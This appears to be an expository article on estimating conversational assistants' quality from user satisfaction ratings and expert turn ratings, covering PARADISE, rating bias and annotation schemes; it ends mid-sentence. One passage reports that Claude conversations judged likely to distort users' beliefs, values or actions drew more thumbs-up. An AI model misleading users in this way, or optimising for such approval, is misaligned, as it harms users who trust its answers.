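# Estimating the quality of conversational assistants from user satisfaction ratings and expert turn ratings

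## What is being estimated and who can label it

Conversational assistants book tables, look up bus times, answer questions and control devices in the home. Their developers need to know which conversations went well but cannot ask about every one, so they collect quality ratings for a sample and train a model, an *estimator*, to predict ratings for the rest. The ratings come from users or from trained annotators who read or listen to the record afterwards. Work on this problem began with the telephone systems of the 1990s, and most direct comparisons of the two kinds of rating used voice systems built between then and 2023.

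*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) includes an invented conversation that shows why it matters exactly what people rate. A user asks for the score of the Giants game, and the assistant gives the halftime score for the New York Giants football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco Giants baseball team, who they believe are playing the Cubs. The assistant answers that the team lost to the Yankees last night and plays the Cubs at 7 this evening. This settles the original question and corrects the user's belief that a game was under way. The user then accepts an offer of more sports news.

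The first response is a failure on its own, but Komma and colleagues count the whole dialogue as good because people talking to each other also misunderstand, clarify and rephrase all the time. Conversely, a booking that takes twelve correct and polite steps where three would do is a poor experience, even though no single step is bad. Averaging the quality of the turns therefore does not reliably give the quality of the dialogue.

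### Terms

A *task-oriented dialogue system* is an assistant that helps a user do something specific, such as make a booking or find a bus time. The ideal dialogue meets the user's goal in as few steps as possible. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, contrast this with open-ended chat, where a long conversation is a good sign. A *turn* here means one user request and the system's response to it, which some papers, including the survey, call an exchange. A *dialogue* is all the turns of one session.

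People loosely use "quality" for three things that need separate names. *User satisfaction* is the opinion of the person who held the conversation. *Expert-rated quality* is the judgment of a trained annotator who was not the user. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) separates the two because only users can determine their own satisfaction, while annotators should be able to ignore things like a dislike of the synthetic voice and attend to how the dialogue went. *Task success* is whether the user's goal was met. Researchers can check it objectively in an experiment that gives each user a goal with a known answer. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues) points out that with real users there is no known answer to check against, so someone usually has to judge whether the goal was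 met.

These three can differ widely. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on large language models, to judge whether a medical-records program met privacy requirements. Two experts had already worked out the right answers. The programmers' average ratings of the assistant's answers ranged from 3.27 to 3.34 out of 4, where 3 meant "agree". Measured against the experts' answers, the assistant scored 0.38 out of 1 on whether a requirement was met and 0.20 on where in the code to look. In one case it cited the code for resetting a password when the requirement concerned creating one, and the programmer strongly agreed. Satisfaction ratings from people who cannot easily check an answer are weak evidence of whether it is right.

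### Four kinds of label

Users and experts can each rate single turns or whole dialogues, which gives four kinds of label. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) collected three of them for Amazon's Alexa in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, and both user examples below come from that paper.

| Who rates | What they rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
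| User | Each turn | Bodigutla and colleagues asked eight users to rate Alexa's responses from 1 to 5 as they pursued set goals |
| User | Whole dialogue | Bodigutla and colleagues collected 1,042 end-of-session ratings, from "very dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", from ten users |
| Expert | Each turn | Schmitt and colleagues had three annotators score all 4,885 turns of 200 calls to a bus information line |
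| Expert | Whole dialogue | Komma and colleagues had annotators give 3,674 dialogues an overall score from 1 to 5 |

The expert schemes differ in what experts score. They score the dialogue up to each turn in Interaction Quality (IQ), each response by itself in Response Quality (RQ), and the turns and then the whole dialogue in Dialog Quality Annotation (DQA).

User ratings of single turns are the hardest to get from ordinary use. In one early laboratory study that Schmitt and colleagues describe, participants followed a script, and the system stopped after every step while they voted. Researchers still want these ratings because one score for a whole conversation cannot show which response caused a problem. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) makes this argument for assistants built on large language models and relies on turn-by-turn feedback from the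 original users.

### PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) introduced the first widely used method for predicting user satisfaction. It began with a comparison of two train-timetable systems that existing methods could not settle. One system explicitly confirmed the details it had heard. It completed more tasks, but its dialogues ran about twice as long. The other confirmed details as part of its next question and finished sooner. Which system is better depends on how much extra time a completed task is worth, and PARADISE derives this from users' own satisfaction scores.

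The procedure runs as follows. Researchers give users tasks with known answers, log the conversations, and have each user fill in a questionnaire at the end. They then fit a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the questionnaire score from task success and from various *dialogue costs*:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

- κ (kappa) is task success. It compares the facts that the dialogue conveyed (departure city, arrival city, time) with the answer key, and corrects for matches that chance alone would produce: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the actual rate of matches and P(E) the rate expected by chance.
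- Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings.
- N converts a measure to standard deviations above or below its mean, N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation, so that seconds and counts become comparable.
- α and the wᵢ are the weights that the regression finds.

Walker and colleagues illustrate it with invented data for 16 users, eight per system. The regression puts a weight of 0.40 on task success and 0.78 on repair utterances. Total length drops out because it correlates so closely with repairs (0.91) that it adds nothing. When the first system corrects a misheard departure city, its task success (κ) is 0.70, which is 0.71 standard deviations above the average for comparable stretches of dialogue. It also needs six repair utterances, which is 0.72 standard deviations above the average of four. Its predicted performance is therefore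 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28. The second system gets the city right less often but needs far fewer repairs and scores 0.45, so on these weights a builder should copy the second system.

Once the weights exist, nobody has to fill in a questionnaire again, which is what makes the regression an estimator. On real data it works moderately well. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, fitted it to 219 dialogues with ELVIS, an AT&T system of the late 1990s that read people their email over the phone:

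Performance = 0.27 · Comp + 0.54 · MRS − 0.09 · BargeIn% + 0.15 · Rejection%

Comp is whether users believed they had completed the task, which earlier results had shown to predict satisfaction better than the objective check. MRS is how well the system recognized speech, and it has the largest weight. BargeIn% is how often users interrupted, and Rejection% is how often the system said it had not understood. The positive weight on Rejection% looks odd, since it would mean that more rejections go with higher satisfaction. It probably reflects the overlap with MRS, which already includes rejections, and this is a reason not to read single weights as causes. Together the four measures explained 39% of the variation in users' scores (R² = 0.39), and about the same share on dialogues held out of the fitting.

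### Objections to PARADISE

Researchers have disputed from the start whether the weights carry over to another system. The 1997 paper urged caution, but *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) tested three voice systems and concluded that the models generalize well across them. In the figures that Deriu and colleagues reproduce from that study, a model fitted to ELVIS explained 42% of the variation on ELVIS itself, 55% on a train-schedule system and 36% on a voice-dialing system.

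A later test had the opposite result. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted the regression to two successive versions of one weather-information service, with 76 and 68 users. They predicted the questionnaire items about dialogue management, and the two fitted equations had no predictor in common. In the first version, being told that the requested forecast did not exist hurt satisfaction most. In the second, a new dialogue manager steered users toward forecasts that did exist, and that predictor dropped out of the equation. The weights are therefore useful for finding what currently annoys the users of one system, but they become outdated when the builders fix it. A team that relies on PARADISE should expect to collect new questionnaires after any substantial change.

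Models seem to transfer even less well between kinds of user. In the 2000 study, a model fitted to novices explained 47% of the variation among them and 4% among experienced users of the voice-dialing system. Given the 36% above, the change of system alone probably does not explain such a large drop. Bodigutla and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to look for other methods, and recruited equal numbers of novice and experienced users for their own end-of-session ratings.

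Schmitt and colleagues object that PARADISE cannot score a dialogue at an arbitrary point while it is in progress, which a system must do to know when to change its approach or pass a caller to a human operator. PARADISE can score a completed part of a task, as in the departure-city example, but its weights come from ratings of whole dialogues. Using them this way assumes that what pleases users in the whole dialogue also pleases them in each part of it, an assumption the 1997 paper said needed testing.

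The target is also open to doubt, because PARADISE adds up answers to questions as different as whether the synthetic voice was clear and whether the user would use the system regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič relay Hone and Graham's objection that the sum is meaningful only if every item measures the same thing, which nobody had shown. Task success and dialogue costs may also leave out much of what people care about. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, by Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, applied the method to conversations between librarians and patrons and found that these two factors did not predict satisfaction well. The amount of overlapping talk in the parts unrelated to the task helped somewhat, presumably because it was a sign of rapport.

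The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) described PARADISE as mostly a reference point for newer methods, but it is still used. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted it to their coding-assistant dialogues and found that long responses and repeated information-giving lowered satisfaction, that taking the initiative raised it, and that task success dropped out of the model. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, the missing task-success term is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the gap they found between what users approved of and what was correct.

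### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Studies of these labels report their results in several different measures, and the choice can make the same ratings look good or bad.

*Pearson correlation* (r) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. *Spearman correlation* (ρ, rho) measures how closely their rank orders agree, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose users rate five dialogues 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an estimator gives them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. Both put the dialogues in the same order, so ρ is 1, but r is only 0.75. For a linear regression, R² on the data used for fitting is the square of r between predicted and actual scores, so the 39% for ELVIS corresponds to an r of about 0.62.

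A constant error changes neither correlation. If one annotator rates four turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations equal 1 even though the annotators never agree.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how often two raters agree exactly, corrected for chance agreement. It has the same form as the κ in PARADISE, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each score. If two annotators sort 100 dialogues into good and bad, agree on 80, and each call half of them good, chance would give 50 matches and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 90 of them good, chance would give 82 matches, and the same 80% agreement yields a kappa of −0.11. Unweighted kappa also counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so ratings on a five-point scale can have a low kappa and a high ρ.

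When most dialogues go well, an estimator can have high *accuracy*, the share of correct predictions, without distinguishing good dialogues from bad ones. If 90 of 100 dialogues are satisfactory, an estimator that calls every dialogue satisfactory is right 90% of the time. *Unweighted average recall* (UAR) averages the share of each class that the estimator gets right, so the same estimator scores (1.0 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.50. With five classes, always guessing the same one scores 0.20, which is the baseline for UAR on five-point ratings. Like plain kappa, UAR gives no credit for a near miss.

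Builders who mainly want to find bad dialogues use three measures for the dissatisfied class. *Precision* is the share of flagged dialogues that are bad, and *recall* is the share of bad dialogues that the estimator flagged. The *F-score* (or F1) combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 20 dialogues in 100 are bad and an estimator flags 25, of which 15 are bad, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and the F-score is 0.67.

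All three depend on the rating cutoff a study chooses. Bodigutla and colleagues treat ratings below 3 as dissatisfied, while Komma and colleagues also count dialogues rated 3 as defective, so their F-scores are not directly comparable.

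## Asking users at the end of a dialogue, and why their ratings are noisy

The simplest way to learn what a user thought of a conversation is to ask when it ends. Teams often use a scale from 1 to 5, but they ask different questions. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize competition in 2018. Its users were asked "how likely would you talk to this social bot again?" Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, paid crowd workers to try a restaurant-information system and asked them "Do you think this dialogue was successful?" on a six-point scale. A conversation can succeed without making the user want another, so an estimator trained on answers to one question may predict answers to the other poorly.

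When users are asked for ratings also varies. In *Estimation method of user satisfaction using N-gram-based dialog history model* (2010), Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda had people use a voice-controlled music player at home for at least five songs, or for over forty minutes, and then fill in an online questionnaire. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues asked users of OpenHands, a coding agent built on large language models, for a rating out of five stars each time it finished a piece of work, so that the rating would concern something specific and recent. Many products instead put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every response and let users choose whether and when to rate.

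The way a rating scale is presented can also change the ratings. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), crowd workers rated chatbot output for readability and coherence. The mean rating was 72.94 among workers who saw an anchor (a reference point for the scale) and 58.92 among those who did not. The workers were rating text rather than their own conversations, but the gap is large enough that a team tracking ratings over time should avoid redesigning the rating form.

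### Users who do not answer

Response rates depend heavily on how a product asks. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022), a chatbot requested a score at the end of every conversation, and 307 of 760 users (40%) gave one. Users of OpenHands rated about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions. Users respond less often to buttons they can ignore. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks in 2025. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. Written comments are also rare. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contain any feedback on the answers.

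A low response rate is not a problem in itself, since 5% of a million conversations is still 50,000 ratings. The trouble starts when satisfied and dissatisfied users answer at different rates. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 dialogues satisfy the user, that satisfied users answer 5% of the time, and that dissatisfied users, who have something to complain about, answer 15% of the time. The team receives 35 satisfied ratings and 45 dissatisfied ones. It concludes that 35 / 80 = 44% of dialogues went well, when the true figure is 70%. In general,

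Observed share satisfied = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · d)

where p is the true share, s is the response rate of satisfied users and d that of dissatisfied users. Only the ratio of s to d matters, so doubling both response rates leaves the 44% where it was. So does collecting more dialogues. With 80 ratings, the usual 95% margin of error runs from 33% to 55%, and with 800 it runs from 40% to 47%. The extra ratings make the team more confident in a wrong number. If the two rates were the other way round, the same 1,000 dialogues would appear 88% satisfactory.

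It is hard to find out which way the skew goes in a real product, because we don't know how satisfied the users who gave no rating were. Chen and colleagues instead compared rated with unrated sessions on 15 features, including the user's tone and the agent's mistakes. Users who gave ratings sent more messages (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no difference), and every other difference was around 0.1 or less. This is evidence against a skew as large as the one in the example above, at least for this product, but only to the extent that dissatisfaction shows in the features they measured, which it may not when a user quietly gives up.

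The figures from Papangelis and colleagues suggest a skew in the opposite direction from the example. Their chatbot offered to tell users a story about a party. Of the 532 users who accepted, 44% rated the conversation, with an average of 3.63. Of the 228 who declined, about a third rated it, with an average of 3.00. The happier group was therefore more willing to answer, but this barely changes the overall average, which was 3.48 among those who answered and would have been 3.44 if everyone had answered and each group's average had stayed the same.

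How users give feedback probably affects how positive it is, too. Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the tone of what developers typed after each response, and it labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. OpenHands users, by contrast, gave an average rating of 4.07 stars out of 5. These are different products, but the gap makes sense because a user who wants a better answer has to say what was wrong with the last one, while a satisfied user can just carry on.

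A change in who answers can also look like a change in the system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. It found that the share of conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year. One explanation it offers is that fewer people reported basic failures as the models improved, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. How much of the rise this accounts for cannot be determined from the data.

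The interface accounts for some of the missing feedback. Nam and colleagues think that developers have no reason to interrupt their work to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and found other obstacles, including the difficulty of verifying an answer and explaining what is wrong with it. They then built an interface to reduce these obstacles, and 20 people who tried both gave more and better feedback with it than in ordinary ChatGPT. A better interface can raise the response rate, but a team still has to check whether the rate rises equally among satisfied and dissatisfied users.

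### Paid testers who do not follow the task

Paying testers solves the problem of users not giving ratings, but a paid tester does not actually need a restaurant. Su and colleagues say that in their experience, such testers do not follow the set goal exactly at least 20% of the time. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. The tester has to find an expensive restaurant serving English food and get its phone number and address. The system suggests a place called Cote, and the tester asks for the phone number, gets it, and says thanks and goodbye. The dialogue is a failure by the objective check because the address never came up, but the tester rates it a success because the system answered everything they asked.

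The objective label is unfair here because the system did nothing wrong. The tester's label also has a weakness, because someone who really had to get to the restaurant would have asked for the address, and their rating would have covered how the system handled that request. If testers tend to skip the fiddly parts of a task, their ratings will provide little information about how the system handles those parts, however many testers are hired.

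The same Cambridge group had earlier dealt with the problem by keeping only the dialogues on which the objective check and the tester agreed. In the 2015 experiment, the group collected about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones, so the two labels disagreed on roughly 40%. That is about twice the 20% figure, which suggests that straying from the task is not the only cause. The 2016 paper adds that crowd workers often give inaccurate answers. Because the filter works only with set tasks, the group turned to methods that estimate success without a known goal.

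### Generous and strict users

Two people can have much the same conversation and rate it differently. The party story that Papangelis and colleagues used was a disguised personality test. The chatbot asked users whether they liked parties and whether they would approach someone who looked sad, and the researchers scored the answers for extraversion and agreeableness. Among the 195 users whose answers they could interpret, more agreeable people gave higher ratings (p = 0.02). The link with extraversion was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.098).

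Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the story measured agreeableness with just two questions, and in a pilot test the answers to its agreeableness questions did not correlate well with each other. Agreeable people were also more likely to accept the story and leave a rating, which narrowed the range of agreeableness in the sample. Even so, giving every user a personality test would probably leave most of the differences between their ratings unexplained.

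Experience with the system has a clearer effect, both on how people use the scale and on the conversations themselves. In the music-player study, users who said they understood what words to say to the system were more satisfied (ρ = 0.45), while understanding how to use the microphone made less difference (ρ = 0.18). The system misrecognized 35% of the words of the most satisfied users and 54% of the words of the least satisfied, who needed about twice as many utterances for each song played. The least satisfied users' ratings therefore partly reflected worse conversations, whether because of their voices, their equipment or their habits of speech.

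Generous scoring also makes it harder to distinguish between conversations at the top of the scale. Of the 3,608 Gunrock conversations that Liang and colleagues analyzed, 44% received a 5, and no other score accounted for more than 18%. They also relay a finding by Amazon's Alexa team that users who had given several conversations the same score could still clearly rank them by preference.

### Voice, attitudes and being agreed with

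Users' ratings also reflect things that have little to do with how the conversation went. Schmitt and colleagues list attitudes toward dialogue systems in general, the synthetic voice and the user's surroundings as influences on satisfaction scores, which is plausible, but they don't measure these effects. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment, described by Papangelis and colleagues, in which a text chatbot used the same five prepared sentences with every participant. The participants' extraversion and agreeableness predicted their evaluations better than the chatbot's behavior did. Because the chatbot varied so little, this result may overstate how much personality matters in ordinary use, but it shows that people can rate nearly identical behavior differently.

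Whether a voice's effect on ratings counts as an error depends on what the team wants to estimate. If people dislike the voice, their satisfaction is lower, and a measure of satisfaction should show it. But the same ratings would mislead a team that wants to know whether its new way of confirming bookings is an improvement, particularly if the voice changed in the same release.

A more serious problem is that people like to be agreed with. In the Claude data, conversations that *Who's in Charge?* classified as having moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, often because they already regretted it.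 This suggests that users give lower ratings when they notice harm but can rate a harmful conversation highly when they do not, much as the Copilot users in the previous section approved of wrong answers. It does not prove that users prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### One score for many turns

A single overall score does not show which responses affected it, and in the music-player study each user's score covered more than 100 utterances on average. In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) tried to infer satisfaction at each step from the overall score, hoping to avoid having to collect turn ratings.

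They first labeled each utterance by its function, such as a greeting, a question or an opinion. For each overall score from 1 to 7, they trained a separate hidden Markov model on the dialogues with that score. Each model represents how likely one kind of utterance is to follow another. They then joined the seven models and found the most probable path through the combined model for a new dialogue. If an utterance fell in the part trained on dialogues rated 2, it received a 2. They also added a neutral part, trained on all the dialogues, for utterances such as greetings that occur in both good and bad dialogues.

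The method beat random guessing and, on some measures, came close to a model trained on actual turn ratings. Schmitt and colleagues pointed out that its results were closer to chance than that model's were. Both accounts can be right, because models trained on turn ratings were weak at the time. The one that Schmitt and colleagues cite from the same group had an unweighted average recall of 0.20 to 0.24, when chance was about 0.14. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because the overall scores came from an annotator who imagined herself as the user, rather than from many users with different standards.

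Hara and colleagues predicted each user's one overall rating from the sequence of steps in the session. This is less ambitious than recovering turn ratings, though Schmitt and colleagues cite the study as a second failure to do that. The best model put 34.4% of users in the right class out of six, five for the satisfaction levels and one for users who could not complete the task. It identified that last group very well but predicted satisfaction levels poorly. Among the 449 users who completed the task, it was right about 30% of the time, while always guessing "satisfied", the most common answer, would have been right 35% of the time.

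Both studies used small models that saw the type of each utterance but not its content, so modern methods might do better. More data would help such a method learn which kinds of response tend to occur in badly rated dialogues, but would still not show which response annoyed a particular user. Asking users sooner, as OpenHands does after each piece of work, addresses this more directly, although a coding agent can take many steps in a single piece of work.

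### Whether low ratings point to real failures

Some evidence suggests that ratings from users of current assistants are informative despite these sources of error. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated, concrete failures, such as failed tests and missing software, with users growing more frustrated as attempts to fix them dragged on. Across all rated sessions, higher ratings were weakly correlated (about 0.1) with users saving the agent's code and sending it to a shared repository. Nam and colleagues found 32 turns on which a developer had both clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and written something with a clear tone. The rating and the tone matched more often than chance would explain, but 32 turns is a very small sample.

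High user ratings are less reliable. An expert who reread 50 of the Gunrock conversations that users had scored 5 gave 27 of them a lower score.

Written complaints are more useful than scores alone because they can describe the fault, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy signal for training a model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had language models revise the answer with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and 70% when it did not. The smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the objection and 26% without.

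Another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on these real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) in a second test, where the researchers planted errors and generated the complaints artificially. There the smaller model fixed 78% of the errors when given the complaint and 43% without it. Neither test is conclusive alone, but their results are consistent, and it seems unlikely that user complaints are mostly noise.

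### Which errors more ratings remove

It helps to think of a rating as a sum:

Rating = quality of the dialogue + bias + the user's own tendency + random error

Random error comes from things like pressing the wrong number, passing moods and indecision between 3 and 4. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. The Gunrock scores have a standard deviation of 1.39, so the standard error of the average is 0.14 for 100 independent ratings and 0.014 for 10,000. If the wording of the question raises every score by 0.3, both averages are 0.3 too high.

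| Source of error | Kind | Do more ratings help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, moods, wavering between scores | Random error | Yes | A clearer question |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users answer at different rates | Bias | No | Pursuing answers from a random sample of users |
| Paid testers skip parts of the task | Mostly bias | No | Recruiting people who have the need already |
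| Wording and presentation of the scale | Bias | No | Keeping the form fixed |
| Users approve of answers that are wrong | Bias, if the target is correctness | No | Checking the answers separately |
| Generosity, experience, personal needs | Real differences between users | For a system's average, yes; for one dialogue, no | Several ratings from each user |
| One score for many turns | Missing detail | Partly | Asking sooner, or rating turns |

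Some of the variation that researchers often call noise reflects real differences between users. If a person would give the same conversation the same score when asked again, the score is a stable fact about that person, even if nobody else would agree with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan. An assistant needs to know this before it suggests dinner to that user again, but the complaint is no reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. When they had a language model sort real complaints, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

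An estimator given only the transcript cannot predict such differences, so it cannot distinguish them from random error. Separating the two requires repeated ratings from the same people. The ten users who rated whole sessions for Bodigutla and colleagues gave about a hundred ratings each, enough to distinguish a strict user from a bad conversation. Ordinary products rarely get repeated ratings. Only 12.75% of OpenHands users contributed ratings in more than one session, and most of those did so in just two.

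## Having trained annotators rate each turn

Trained annotators can rate every turn of a conversation after it ends, without interrupting the user. The same few people rate all the dialogues, so the labels don't depend on how generous each user is, and dialogues get ratings even when users ignore the request for one. But annotators have to infer from the record what the user wanted, and they have their own rating habits.

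Trained annotators agree poorly without detailed instructions. In an earlier experiment that Schmitt and colleagues describe, two experts scored each turn for qualities such as smoothness, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.32. Schmitt and colleagues wrote rules to improve agreement, and researchers at Amazon later wrote different ones.

### Interaction Quality

Interaction Quality (IQ) annotators score how the dialogue has gone up to each turn, from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad), taking the user's point of view as objectively as they can. Schmitt and colleagues had three advanced students of computer science and engineering rate 200 calls made in 2006 to Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three other students later rated another 201 calls, using an online form that showed the whole call and played its audio (Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues, 2015,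 *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*).

There are 16 rules, and these matter most:

- Every dialogue starts at 5, because nothing has gone wrong yet.
- The score normally moves by at most one point per turn.
- It can fall by two points if the user becomes very angry or suddenly frustrated, and straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses, for example when a frustrated user hangs up.
- It can rise by two points if users realize that they were causing the trouble, change their approach and succeed.
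- After a long bad stretch, it should recover slowly.
- It need not fall when the system tells the user that a request is out of scope.
- When the user moves on to an independent query, the annotator disregards what came before, except that the new query begins with the last score of the old one.

Because the IQ score carries forward, a good response can get a low score after earlier mistakes. In one of the bus calls, the caller asks for the 28X bus and the system recognizes this as 56C. It then proposes an 11 p.m. departure three times, although the caller keeps correcting it. A score that falls one point per turn drops from 5 to 1 in four turns, so it could already be 1 by this stage. Some ten turns later, the system correctly confirms that the caller is going to the airport, but the IQ score for that response would probably still be low. To find faulty responses in IQ data, a builder has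 to look for turns where the score drops.

The three students' exact scores often differed (mean kappa 0.31), but they ranked the turns similarly (ρ = 0.72). Ultes and colleagues got 0.54 for the same ratings with a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point difference as a quarter of a four-point difference. The second group of students had a weighted kappa of 0.50 and a ρ of 0.69, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of raters.

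The rating rules produce some of this agreement. Annotators all start at 5 and move in small steps, so each score depends largely on the one before it, and the 4,885 turns contain far fewer than 4,885 independent judgments.

All three students gave different scores on 21% of turns, so a majority vote could not settle every final label. Schmitt and colleagues compared the median with the mean rounded to a whole number. They chose the median because a student's own score matched it on 70% of turns on average, against 61% for the rounded mean. The median did better partly because it is always a score that one of the three students gave, while the rounded mean may not be. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1, for example, the median is 4 but the mean rounds to 3. The mean did slightly better on rank correlation (0.884 against 0.874). The median therefore makes sense for an estimator that must pick one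 of five classes, but an estimator that predicts a continuous score loses nothing by using the unrounded mean.

IQ also works outside bus information. In *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore had two annotators apply the same rules to 120 calls to commercial customer service systems. On the 40 calls that both annotators rated, their ratings correlated at ρ = 0.72 in one business area and 0.66 in the other. The systems first established why the customer was calling and then collected the details, so each call mostly kept to one purpose.

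### Response Quality

People use Alexa differently. In an invented example from Bodigutla and colleagues, a user asks for the latest hits, then interrupts the music to cancel an evening appointment. Alexa replies, "Sorry I don't know that one," and the user asks it to cancel the 7 p.m. event if it is raining. A running score for this session would be hard to interpret.

Bodigutla and colleagues designed RQ for such sessions. Annotators listen to the audio and have the whole conversation available, but they judge each response by itself:

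| Score | What the response did |
|---|---|
| 5, excellent | Understood the request and met it completely and efficiently |
| 4, good | Met the request, but with unneeded information or extra turns |
| 3, OK | Understood the request, and either met part of it or explained how to get it done |
| 2, bad | Understood the request but did nothing to meet it |
| 1, terrible | Failed to understand or meet the request |

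*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* by Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the work, defined the top three scores more vaguely, as meeting the request partially, mostly or completely. The revised definitions refer to things an annotator can hear, such as an extra turn, so they are probably easier to apply consistently.

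Annotators also use what the user says next as evidence. In the Giants conversation from the first section, the halftime score seems like a sensible answer until the user says they meant the baseball team. An RQ annotator would give that response a low score and the next one a high score. An IQ annotator could still give the second response a lower score because of the first failure.

Users follow up on good answers as well as bad ones, so a follow-up alone doesn't show that an answer failed. Komma and colleagues distinguish a user who rewords a failed request from one who asks the price of milk, gets it, and then asks about organic milk. Their estimator often confused the two. Instructions for human annotators should also cover the difference.

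Three annotators rate each turn, and the label is the average of their scores.

### The comparison on Alexa

Bodigutla and colleagues tested RQ and IQ with eight users who pursued 30 set goals. For 15 goals the users rated each response from 1 to 5, and for the other 15 they rated how the interaction had gone so far. Six annotators then scored the turns, three using each scheme.

| | RQ | IQ |
|---|---|---|
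| Turns annotated | 950 | 700 |
| Agreement among annotators (ρ) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of their average with users' turn ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

IQ did much worse here than on bus calls because annotators could not agree where one interaction ended and the next began. When they marked the start of each new interaction, their kappa was only 0.16. In the appointment example, the request to cancel the event if it is raining could be a retry of the failed request or a new request involving the weather. An annotator who hears a retry keeps the failure in mind and raises the score slowly, while one who hears a new request disregards the failure. Because each score depends on the last, a single disagreement about a boundary can affect many turns.

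The comparison was small, and RQ's designers ran it. Because the goals were split, the two schemes were apparently tested on different conversations and by different annotators. Six of the eight Alexa domains treated every request as independent, which suits a scheme that judges responses one by one. Users were sometimes unsure how to rate the interaction so far. The researchers left those turns out, which should have helped IQ, but users' difficulty with the task may still explain some of IQ's low correlation with user ratings.

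None of this seems enough to explain a gap as large as 0.94 against 0.20, and the boundary marks offer a more direct explanation. However, the 0.94 for RQ may overstate how well its raters agree. When three novices used RQ on 400 turns, their agreement was 0.75, about the same as for IQ on bus calls. The results suggest that IQ is unreliable for sessions that change subject, but they provide little evidence about which scheme is better for sessions that don't.

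### Dialog Quality Annotation

Komma and colleagues extended RQ to whole dialogues, for cases like the Giants conversation where a dialogue is better than its worst turn suggests. One failed turn can also spoil a dialogue whose other turns went well. In another of their invented examples, a user asks where a package is and gets a good answer, asks what is in it and is told that the system is having trouble, then asks for a notification and gets a reasonable reply.

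DQA annotators see the entire dialogue and first rate every response from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). They then rate the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answer questions about the dialogue:

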